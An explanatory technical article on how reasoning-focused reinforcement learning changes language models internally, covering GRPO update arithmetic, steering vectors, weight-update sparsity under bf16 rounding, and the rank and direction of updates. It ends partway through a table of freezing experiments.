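# What long reinforcement-learning runs for reasoning change inside language models

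## How reasoning models are trained, and what a steering vector is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long solution, often with false starts and corrections, before it answers. Developers first pretrain a neural network by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. They then train this pretrained model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its 671-billion-parameter pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its solutions grew steadily longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back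 over its steps.

How training changed the network internally is much less clear than how it changed the scores. Training may have done little more than activate abilities the pretrained model already had, in which case adding one constant vector to the network's internal activity should have about the same effect. Or thousands of rounds of training may have created mechanisms whose effects no such vector can reproduce. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a fairly precise understanding of what the training does and what adding a vector can and can't do.

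### One step of reasoning RL

Papers usually call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and a shorter name is "reasoning RL". The base model is the model before this training.

One step goes like this. The model samples several answers to the same problem. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, in the simplest version 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and the difference is that answer's advantage. Then it changes the weights so that every token of an above-average answer becomes a little more probable and every token of a below-average answer a little less. For a question $q$ with sampled answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the policy gradient (the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$) is

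$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})\right], \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, given the question and the preceding tokens of that answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and explains why subtracting an average is harmless. Because probabilities sum to one, subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the estimate unchanged on average and makes it less noisy.

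Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model's four answers are 408, 398, 418 and 428. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Every token of the right answer gets the same +0.75, including tokens in any detour the model recovered from. But the push on a token's logit (its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities) also depends on the token's probability. It is proportional to the advantage times one minus that probability. For a "wait" with a probability of 20%, this product is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. For a token with a probability of 99%, it is only 0.0075.

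If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can't improve a base model that never samples a correct solution. A single step only makes answers that the current model already writes more or less likely. A long run is less constrained, because each round samples from the model produced by earlier updates.

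DeepSeek's version of the method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this changes +0.75 and −0.25 to about +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues object that this gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always or nearly never solved. With 16 answers, the division multiplies the advantages by about 4 when one answer is right and by 2 when eight are. They object more strongly to a division by answer length, which they found in their formulation of GRPO and in all five of the open-source codebases they checked for a related algorithm, PPO. Because of this division, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 200-token one, so training favours longer wrong answers. When they removed both divisions and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba,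 answers stopped lengthening once the reward levelled off, with no loss of accuracy. Some of the well-known growth in response length may therefore come from the arithmetic of the update rather than from better reasoning.

GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave this penalty a low weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero close to the model it started from.

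### Distilled models and the length of runs

Many models that people call reasoning models never went through reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate them, with no reinforcement learning stage. This method, called distillation, trains a model to predict every token of text that another model wrote, whereas reasoning RL gives the model a single number for each answer it writes itself.

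RL and distillation can give very different results from the same starting model. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RL and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled version reached 72.6%. Comparing a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with the Qwen model it started from measures the effects of distillation.

Developers also combine the two methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as common to fine-tune on worked solutions from existing models first and then run RL. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several public RL runs that start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, including NVIDIA's ProRL. The "base model" in these runs was trained on R1's long solutions before RL began.

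DeepSeek-V3-Base was only pretrained, but DeepSeek reports that some web pages in its training data contain many answers written by OpenAI's models. When Liu and colleagues gave it 500 competition problems, before any RL, it wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its solutions.

Run lengths vary widely. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 10,000 steps. ProRL trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps, and Zhu and colleagues tracked their own run on the same model to step 1,200. Liu and colleagues needed only 27 hours on eight GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024.

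Step counts are only roughly comparable between runs because steps differ in size. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used 2,048 answers per step, four times as many as DeepSeek. Late gains are also not always due to the extra steps. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and DeepSeek attributes the jump to that change.

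### The residual stream and the steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running list of numbers at each token position. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. With $X$ for the stream as it enters a layer,

$$Y = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad Z = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Y))$$

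Attention brings in information from earlier positions, the MLP (a small feedforward network) processes each position separately, and LN rescales the numbers to a standard size. $Z$ then goes into the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Layers communicate by adding to the stream, and an experimenter can add to it too. A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the stream, that the experimenter adds at some layer while the model runs. In the simplest case, which *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) defines, the experimenter adds the same vector in every context and at every position in the answer. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this amounts to changing a layer's bias, the constant term in its arithmetic.

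A steering vector is usually made in one of two ways. The older way is to run the model on contrasting prompts (cheerful and gloomy ones, say), record the stream for each, and subtract one recording from the other. The newer way is to train the vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) put one vector at the end of every layer, froze all the original weights, and ran reasoning RL on the vectors alone. For a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with seven billion weights, 28 layers and a stream 3,584 numbers wide, this means training only about 100,000 numbers.

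Adding the same vector at every position can have different effects from one position to the next. Suppose a vector at the last layer raises one token's logit by 2 everywhere and leaves the others unchanged. If that token had a 10% chance, it now has about 45%, but if it had a 0.01% chance, it now has about 0.07%, and the output hardly changes. In a 2026 study, Sinii and colleagues found that a trained vector of this kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though added at every position, mostly affected the first token of the answer, where it promoted the word "To". The effect of a vector added at an earlier layer varies more, because every later layer reacts differently to the altered stream.

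### Four descriptions of a change

Adding a fixed vector is the most restricted of four ways to describe what training did to a layer. The table lists them from most to least restricted. The last column shows how many numbers each one needs for a stream of width 3,584, or for one 3,584 × 3,584 weight matrix.

| Description | Form | What can vary with the input | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
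| Fixed vector | $h + s$ | nothing | 3,584 |
| Gated vector | $(W + uv^\top)x$ | the strength of one direction | 7,168 |
| Low-rank update, rank 4 | $(W + \sum_{i=1}^{4} u_i v_i^\top)x$ | the strengths of four directions | 28,672 |
| Unrestricted update | $(W + \Delta W)x$ | any linear function of $x$ | 12,845,056 |

A gated vector adds the product $uv^\top$ to a weight matrix $W$. For an input $x$, this adds $u(v^\top x)$ to the output. The direction is always $u$, and the strength is $v^\top x$, which measures how far the input points along $v$. If $v^\top x$ is 2, the layer adds $2u$; if it is 0, the layer adds nothing; if it is −1, the layer subtracts $u$. A fixed vector that pushes the model towards "check the last step" does so equally at every token, while a gated one can have a strong effect after a doubtful calculation and none in the rest of the solution. If $v^\top x$ is the same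 for every input, the gated vector is equivalent to a fixed vector.

A low-rank update is a sum of several such terms. LoRA, the standard method for fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, learns such an update by freezing the original matrix and training only the $u_i$ and $v_i$. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets LoRA as a set of steering directions, each with a strength that depends on the input.

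A trained update may also act along fewer directions than it could. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that trained LoRA adapters added to the model at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. These vectors almost always lay along a single line. This is evidence that the adapters use one direction, but not that they add a fixed vector, because vectors on the same line can differ in size and sign. The adapters also came from fine-tuning on other kinds of tasks, not from reasoning RL.

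The word "steering" covers more than fixed vectors. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that steering comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning with 0.04% of the parameters. But the term they add can depend on the input, and they compare it with supervised fine-tuning, so we can learn little from this result about adding a fixed vector, $h + s$.

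Their algebra still shows that where an intervention acts matters, as well as how freely it can vary. A small shift in an MLP's input changes its output in nearly the same way as a small change in its weights, except that changing the MLP's final matrix has an effect that no input shift can match. Steering after the MLP can supply that effect. Steering at the end of the whole layer has a different limit, because it acts on the MLP's contribution and the stream that bypassed the MLP together, while changing the MLP's weights alters only the contribution.

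### What "reproduces" can mean

Suppose someone adds a direction to the base model and announces that it reproduces the reasoning training. They could mean any of these:

1. The direction induces a behaviour. The base model starts to backtrack, say, or to check its work.
2. It recovers accuracy. The usual measure is the gap recovered: the steered model's gain over the base model, divided by the trained model's gain. If the base model solves 30% of problems, the trained model 70% and the steered model 65%, the gap recovered is 35/40, or 87.5%.
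3. It matches the output probabilities, so that at each point in a solution the steered model gives every possible next token about the same chance as the trained model does.
4. It uses the same internal computation, with the same information passing through the same layers to the same effect.

A model that performs the same computation as the trained model will produce the same probabilities, and so have the same accuracy and behaviour. However, matching the trained model's accuracy and behaviour doesn't guarantee the same probabilities, and matching its probabilities doesn't guarantee the same computation.

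Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflects on its own work more often than V3-Base does, but that its reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. So a steering vector that makes a model write "wait" may recover none of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning.

The 2026 study by Sinii and colleagues shows that interventions can reach similar accuracy through different mechanisms, which the accuracy score alone would not reveal. Adding the word "To" to the end of each prompt raised the accuracy of the unmodified Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the trained last-layer vector. They also trained vectors at other layers, one at a time, and many reached broadly similar accuracy. Yet the shift that the last-layer vector causes in the final state of the residual stream has a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the shifts from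 the other layers (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), while those other shifts have similarities of 0.75 or more with one another.

In the same experiments, several single-layer vectors did as well as a full set with one vector per layer when the model always took its most probable next token, but none did when it sampled from its probabilities. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training a single vector finds the right mechanism but leaves the probabilities too spread out, which matters only when the model samples.

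The base model's hidden states can also be made to match the trained model's exactly. Both models are run on the same text, and the trained model's hidden state minus the base model's is added to the base model's. The states then match by construction, so the match explains nothing. Adila and colleagues call this difference the oracle and use it as a theoretical target. It is a new vector at every token, and computing it requires the trained model.

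## How many stored weights change

The most direct record of what training did is the difference between the weights saved before and after it. Later measurements showed that the number of weights counted as changed depends heavily on how coarsely the computer rounds the numbers it stores. The first counts had suggested that very few weights change, as might be expected if reasoning RL only activated abilities the base model already had.

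### The first counts

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, defined update sparsity as the share of weights that are the same before and after training:

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert\theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. Two weights count as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001.

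In one comparison of published models, RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The 96.0% comes from a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, which isn't reasoning RL. Among the models that learned from rewards on their own freshly sampled answers, mostly in mathematics, the range is 68.5% to 86.0%. The 86.0% is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a purely pretrained model. The others had already been fine-tuned.

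Nearly every matrix in the network had a similar share of changed weights, except for the layer normalization weights, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full rank, unlike the low-rank updates used in LoRA.

The effect of each changed weight depends on the layer's input, so changing only a few weights still wouldn't be equivalent to adding a fixed vector.

### Retraining only the changed weights

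Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the changed weights were enough on their own. They retrained the original model with the same data and settings, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this for PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, and for DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

With PRIME, the second model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the first. The two models had identical values for 90.5% of their weights (94.0% with DPO), and all their weights matched to within 0.0001. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training the subnetwork alone produces nearly the same model as training everything.

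Most of the 90.5% that match are weights that neither run changed, because about 80% of the weights lay outside the PRIME subnetwork. The 9.5% that differ are nearly half of the weights that the second run trained.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with an arbitrary set of weights. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* for on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and measured its accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Full training reached a peak of 35.5%. Training only the weights that had changed in the full run, about a sixth of the total, reached 35.1%, and training a random set of the same size reached 32.9%. The choice of weights made some difference, but the random set came within three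 points of full training.

### Training on the model's own text

RL changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, and the devices that limit how far RL moves a model, such as the penalty for drifting from a reference copy and the clipping of large gradients, explain little of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, with and without these devices. The run with the penalty left 69.8% of weights unchanged, and the run without it left 68.8% unchanged.

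The source of the training text seemed to matter much more. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, with no negative examples, 91.2% of weights stayed the same. Under 8% did when DPO used text unlike the model's own. Their explanation is that a model needs little adjustment to learn from sequences to which it already assigns high probability.

Yu and colleagues' results fit this. On-policy distillation gives the model a detailed signal at every token, as supervised fine-tuning does, but it trains on text the model itself wrote. Distillation left 83.0% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on fixed text from the same starting model left 26.6% unchanged. So a sparse update doesn't require RL's sparse reward.

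RL doesn't always change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a supervised fine-tune of the same distilled 1.5B model that left 60.4% of weights unchanged, and an RL version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that left only 46.5% unchanged. Learning rates also complicate the comparison, because developers usually choose smaller ones for RL. Many of the comparisons use published models whose training differed in several ways at once.

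### How rounding keeps a weight the same

The models in these comparisons store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format. It has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between values are wider for larger numbers. The optimizer usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format, and adds its steps to that copy, while the network computes with the bf16 version. A small step changes the float32 copy immediately, but the bf16 weight changes only when the accumulated steps move that copy past a rounding boundary.

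With Adam, the standard optimizer, the typical step is close to the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. A step of 0.000001 is common in RL.

- A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.000122 apart. The precise copy has to move half that distance, 0.000061, which takes about 61 steps in the same direction.
- A weight of 0.0005 lies where the gap is only about 0.0000038. Half of that is 0.0000019, or about 2 steps.

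However, steps don't all go in the same direction. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, the weight of 0.02 would need about 3,700 steps on average (61 squared), and the weight of 0.0005 about 4. Real training lies between these two cases, and RL is probably closer to the random one than supervised fine-tuning is. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, where training kept pushing the same way, and −0.007 in RL, where the new gradient was essentially unrelated to the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning should therefore move more weights across a boundary, even with equal step sizes.

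### A test that fits the number format

The tolerance of 0.00001 in the original count doesn't fit this format. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. It has moved past more than a hundred bf16 values, yet the test counts it as unchanged. They replaced the absolute tolerance with a relative one:

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

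Neighbouring bf16 values differ by more than 0.39% of their size, so a weight passes this test only if its stored value is identical before and after training. Using this test, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. RL therefore changed fewer weights than fine-tuning did, though it still changed most of them in some runs.

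The appendix to Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that the effect of the tolerance varies between models. Tightening it from 0.00001 to 0.00000001 lowers the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5% for a Mistral model trained with PPO, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeek's 7B maths model.

The next table gives measurements for models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The absolute-tolerance figures come from Wu and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues, and the relative-test figures come from Zhu and colleagues.

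| Trained model | Training | Unchanged, absolute tolerance | Unchanged, relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | RL, maths | 77.4% and 77.9% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder | RL, code | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| JustRL | RL | 34.7% | not measured |
| ProRL | RL, mixed tasks | not measured | 38.4% |
| ProRL v2 | RL, mixed tasks | not measured | 36.3% |

For DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, the two tests differ by about 24 points on the same published model. The tolerance probably doesn't account for all of this difference. In bf16, a change of less than 0.00001 is possible only for weights smaller than about 0.002. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a related model, 5% of the weights were below 0.0016 (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). If the distilled model is similar, only about 6% of its weights are small enough for the tolerance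 to miss a change. The two groups may also have prepared the files differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, figures from the two columns shouldn't be mixed.

### Sparsity at other precisions and step sizes

The unchanged weights start changing when the format is finer or the steps are larger, as expected if rounding is responsible for most of them.

In *RL's Razor*, whose language experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in float32. The resulting models performed identically to the originals, but their updates had no sparsity. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate instead, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

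Single training steps also change few stored weights. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics for 400 steps. In a typical step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. The nonzero gradients contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' earlier inference from PRIME's saved models that about 70% of the weights were never touched. Most weights in Miahi and Belilovsky's models were too large for one step to change their stored values. The median magnitude was between 0.01 and 0.018, and at their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step typically changes only weights smaller than about 0.0008. They couldn't raise the rate much, because training became unstable above about 0.000005.

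Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared several formats during one RL run of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The share of weights that changed per step was:

- 99.5% in float32
- 2.4% in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding than bf16
- 0.6% in bf16
- 0.07% in the coarser FP8

They found at least 98% bf16 sparsity per step in models from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

The optimizer also affects how many weights change. In their 2026 experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, and with plain SGD, which multiplies the gradient by one fixed learning rate. AdamW left 91.3% of weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99% unchanged, with nearly the same average score (55.6% and 55.8%). Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, and Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that this makes many of those steps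 large enough to change the stored value after rounding. They now attribute sparsity to very small updates together with rounding.

The SGD result suggests that most of the weights AdamW changes don't need to change for the model to improve. The true share under SGD may be higher than 0.01%, since these counts again use the absolute tolerance and could miss changes in the smallest weights. Still, two runs with the same gain in accuracy can differ several hundredfold in the number of changed weights, which makes the usual sparsity figures look like an even poorer measure of how much a model has learned.

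### Why different runs change the same weights

Rounding explains why many weights stay the same, but it doesn't obviously explain why separate runs tend to change the same ones. Mukherjee and colleagues trained an already fine-tuned 8B model twice with DPO, using a different random seed each time. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected if the positions had been random. They also compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that used different data as well as a different algorithm and seed. Of the weights that changed in the DPO run, 59.1% also changed in the PRIME run, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

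Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five RL runs that started from the distilled 1.5B model and used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In a middle layer, this ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the positions of the changes were independent between runs. The changes also formed stripes along whole rows or columns of the attention matrices.

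According to part of the three-gate theory, something in the pretrained model must determine where the larger weight changes occur. The argument is that rounding alone can't determine this, because the optimizer keeps its own records in float32.

Rounding could still produce some of the overlap, because small weights cross rounding boundaries easily in every run. Yu and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. The smallest tenth of the weights made up about 30% of the changed ones in DeepScaleR and about 37% in a distilled model from the same start. If the runs had nothing else in common, these proportions would give an overlap of about 27%, compared with 17% for random positions. The actual overlap was 52%. Dividing the weights more finely by size would raise the 27% somewhat, but it would have to nearly double to account for the full overlap.

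To test the cause directly, Zhu and colleagues also rotated or reordered the attention weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's output, then trained it. The overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others. This links the pattern to the base model's weights rather than to the training data. It doesn't show whether the pattern comes from the direction of the gradients or the sizes of the weights, because a rotation also changes which weights are small.

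Different RL runs seem to alter a shared set of easily changed weights but arrive at different solutions. Wu and colleagues compared DeepScaleR layer by layer with another RL model from the same starting point and found that the two updates were almost at right angles. Merging two 7B RL models also lowered their accuracy on grade-school maths problems, while merging two supervised models raised it.

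### Run length

A weight that needs 61 steps in one direction before its stored value changes is unlikely to change in a short run but much more likely to change over thousands of steps. The share of unchanged weights should therefore fall as training continues, though it is less clear how far.

Mukherjee and colleagues followed a PRIME run through 21 saved checkpoints. Sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, fell at first and then seemed to level off at around 80%. About 7% of weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. Many of the same weights must have changed repeatedly, because 20 intervals would otherwise have changed far more than a fifth of the model. The researchers cite R1-Zero as further evidence of levelling off, because 86% of its weights were still unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, over 20 times as many steps as the PRIME run.

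Neither observation shows that there is a floor. The PRIME run lasted fewer than 400 steps, and sparsity would also flatten if the small weights changed early and the larger ones had not yet moved far enough to change their stored values. R1-Zero is much larger than the PRIME model, with 671 billion parameters against 7 billion, and in Mukherjee and colleagues' data larger models have sparser updates. In one model family trained with DPO, 81.4% of the weights stayed the same in the 8B model and 95.2% in the 70B model.

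The runs that started from the distilled 1.5B model allow a closer comparison. By the relative test, DeepScaleR left 53.8% of weights unchanged, while the longer ProRL runs, the first of which lasted more than 3,000 steps, left 38.4% and 36.3% unchanged. This is consistent with sparsity falling as training continued, but the training tasks also differed. DeepScaleR trained only on mathematics, while ProRL trained on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. DeepCoder, which trained on code, left 45.5% unchanged, so the task alone may account for several percentage points of the difference.

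Measurements within a single run avoid this problem, though they cover fewer steps:

- Zhu and colleagues tracked a run from the same distilled model and found more changed weights at step 720 than at 240, and more again at 1,200. The rows and columns with the most changes stayed the same.
- Wu and colleagues found a gradual fall in sparsity during PPO training of 1B and 4B models, while accuracy went up and down.
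- In the 2026 experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, sparsity fell steadily with AdamW but barely moved with SGD. Qwen3-1.7B still had 86.7% of its weights unchanged after 500 steps with AdamW on a varied set of puzzles, and 99.8% with SGD.

The share of weights that change in each step doesn't grow as training continues. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that it quickly fell below 1% and stayed there through 800 steps in 4B and 8B models. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step of their run, roughly three quarters of the weights changing in a step had already changed in an earlier one, compared with about 5% if the positions were random. The total number of changed weights therefore grows much more slowly than the per-step figures suggest.

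By the end of the ProRL runs, more than 60% of the stored weights had changed, so the runs' effects can't be confined to a small subnetwork. That alone doesn't show that long training built anything new, because the same small steps, continued for long enough, would also change most of the weights. A model can also change many weights while moving only a small total distance. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, JustRL changed 65% of its weights, but the whole update was only 0.5% as large as its starting weights. The earlier distillation that produced its starting model had moved the weights by 11.9%.

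## The rank and direction of the weight update

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL's weight updates are nearly full rank. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Cai and colleagues traced over 99% of the improvement in reasoning to the largest component of the updates. Rank counts components regardless of their size, so an update can be nearly full rank even if one component produces almost all of the improvement.

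### Rank and size

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a change in a weight matrix into components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

For an input $x$, component $i$ adds $\sigma_i (v_i^\top x)\,u_i$ to the layer's output. Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ has length 1, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the component's size. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 update has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 0.01. Its rank is 1,000, the highest possible. An input of length 1 along $v_1$ changes the output by 10, while one along any other $v_i$ changes it by 0.01. A random input of length 1 typically has about 0.03 of its length along $v_1$, so the first component adds about 0.3 and the other 999 together add about 0.01. Deleting those 999 components would cut the rank from 1,000 to 1 but hardly affect the output. Adding a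 little random noise to every entry makes almost any matrix full rank.

The first component's share of the total depends on whether we square the singular values before adding them up. It is 99.9% with squaring and only 50% without. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, used the unsquared values. They found that the first component's share grew early in RL training and became larger with LoRA than with full training. Part of the LoRA result follows from LoRA's rank limit, since their adapters had rank 64 and the total was therefore split among at most 64 components.

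Neither measure shows how much a component matters for accuracy. A small component can matter a great deal if most inputs point along it or if later layers are sensitive to it. Deleting the other components and measuring the model's accuracy again tests this directly.

Each component $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ is a gated vector, because its strength depends on the input. Even if one component per matrix were enough, the result would be a gated vector in every matrix of the network rather than a fixed vector.

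### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues have a theory about which directions the update takes. It has three steps, which they call gates.

The first gate limits how much the model's behaviour can change in one step. RL makes answers that the model wrote itself somewhat more or less likely, so its probabilities stay close to what they were. Zhu and colleagues measure the change by the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Many RL algorithms also clip the update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one step. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, then for small steps the change in a weight matrix is bounded by approximately

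$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the right, $\mu$ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the update moves. Curvature here means how strongly the output probabilities react to a change in the weights. With $K = 0.0002$, the bound is 0.02 when $\mu = 1$ and 2 when $\mu = 0.0001$. The same small change in behaviour therefore allows a move 100 times longer where the output probabilities are less sensitive to the weights.

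The second gate concerns direction. Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves a network with some very sensitive directions, which they associate with the largest singular values of its weight matrices, and many insensitive ones. These principal directions, they argue, are the ones RL avoids, because its steps have to keep behaviour nearly constant. They support this with a standard theorem on how far an update can rotate the subspace spanned by the top $k$ directions:

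$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\gamma_k}$$

Here $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ is the update's largest singular value, and $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the original matrix's $k$-th singular value and the next one. If $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ is 0.05 and $\gamma_k$ is 1, the subspace rotates by at most about 3 degrees. The theorem explains why small updates leave the principal directions nearly in place. But it holds for any small update, including one from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain why RL would avoid moving along those directions.

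The third gate is the rounding of stored weights, which hides the smallest changes and makes the pattern look like sparsity.

### Tests of the theory

Measuring curvature directly would take too much compute for models that write long solutions, so Zhu and colleagues used "principal weights" as a substitute. To find them, they rebuilt each weight matrix from its top few components and picked the entries with the largest values. Earlier research had found that disturbing these weights sharply reduces a model's reasoning accuracy.

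The first test compared weight matrices before and after training. RL barely changed the singular values or rotated the top directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. This was true even when the two methods were used to train versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that ended up about equally good at maths. It also held for the long ProRL run, and for models trained with RL to use tools or search the web. However, a smaller update rotates the top directions less, whatever the update's own direction, so the comparison doesn't show whether RL rotated them less because of the direction of its updates or because of their size.

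In the second test, Zhu and colleagues checked which stored weights changed. RL changed fewer principal weights and more small-magnitude weights than chance would predict. The overlap between changed weights and principal weights fell further when they excluded principal weights that were also small. These results fit the theory, but rounding alone would produce much the same pattern, since it hides more of the changes in large weights.

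The rotation experiment, in which the overlap between runs fell to chance in the altered layers, has a similar problem. The rotations of neighbouring attention matrices cancelled out ($RR^\top = I$), but they also rotated the sensitive and insensitive directions, so the changed entries would be in different places whether or not RL avoids the sensitive directions.

Restricting which weights can change is a more direct test. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B several times, each time freezing a different part of the network. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

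| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal half | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal half | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Non-principal half plus small weights | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

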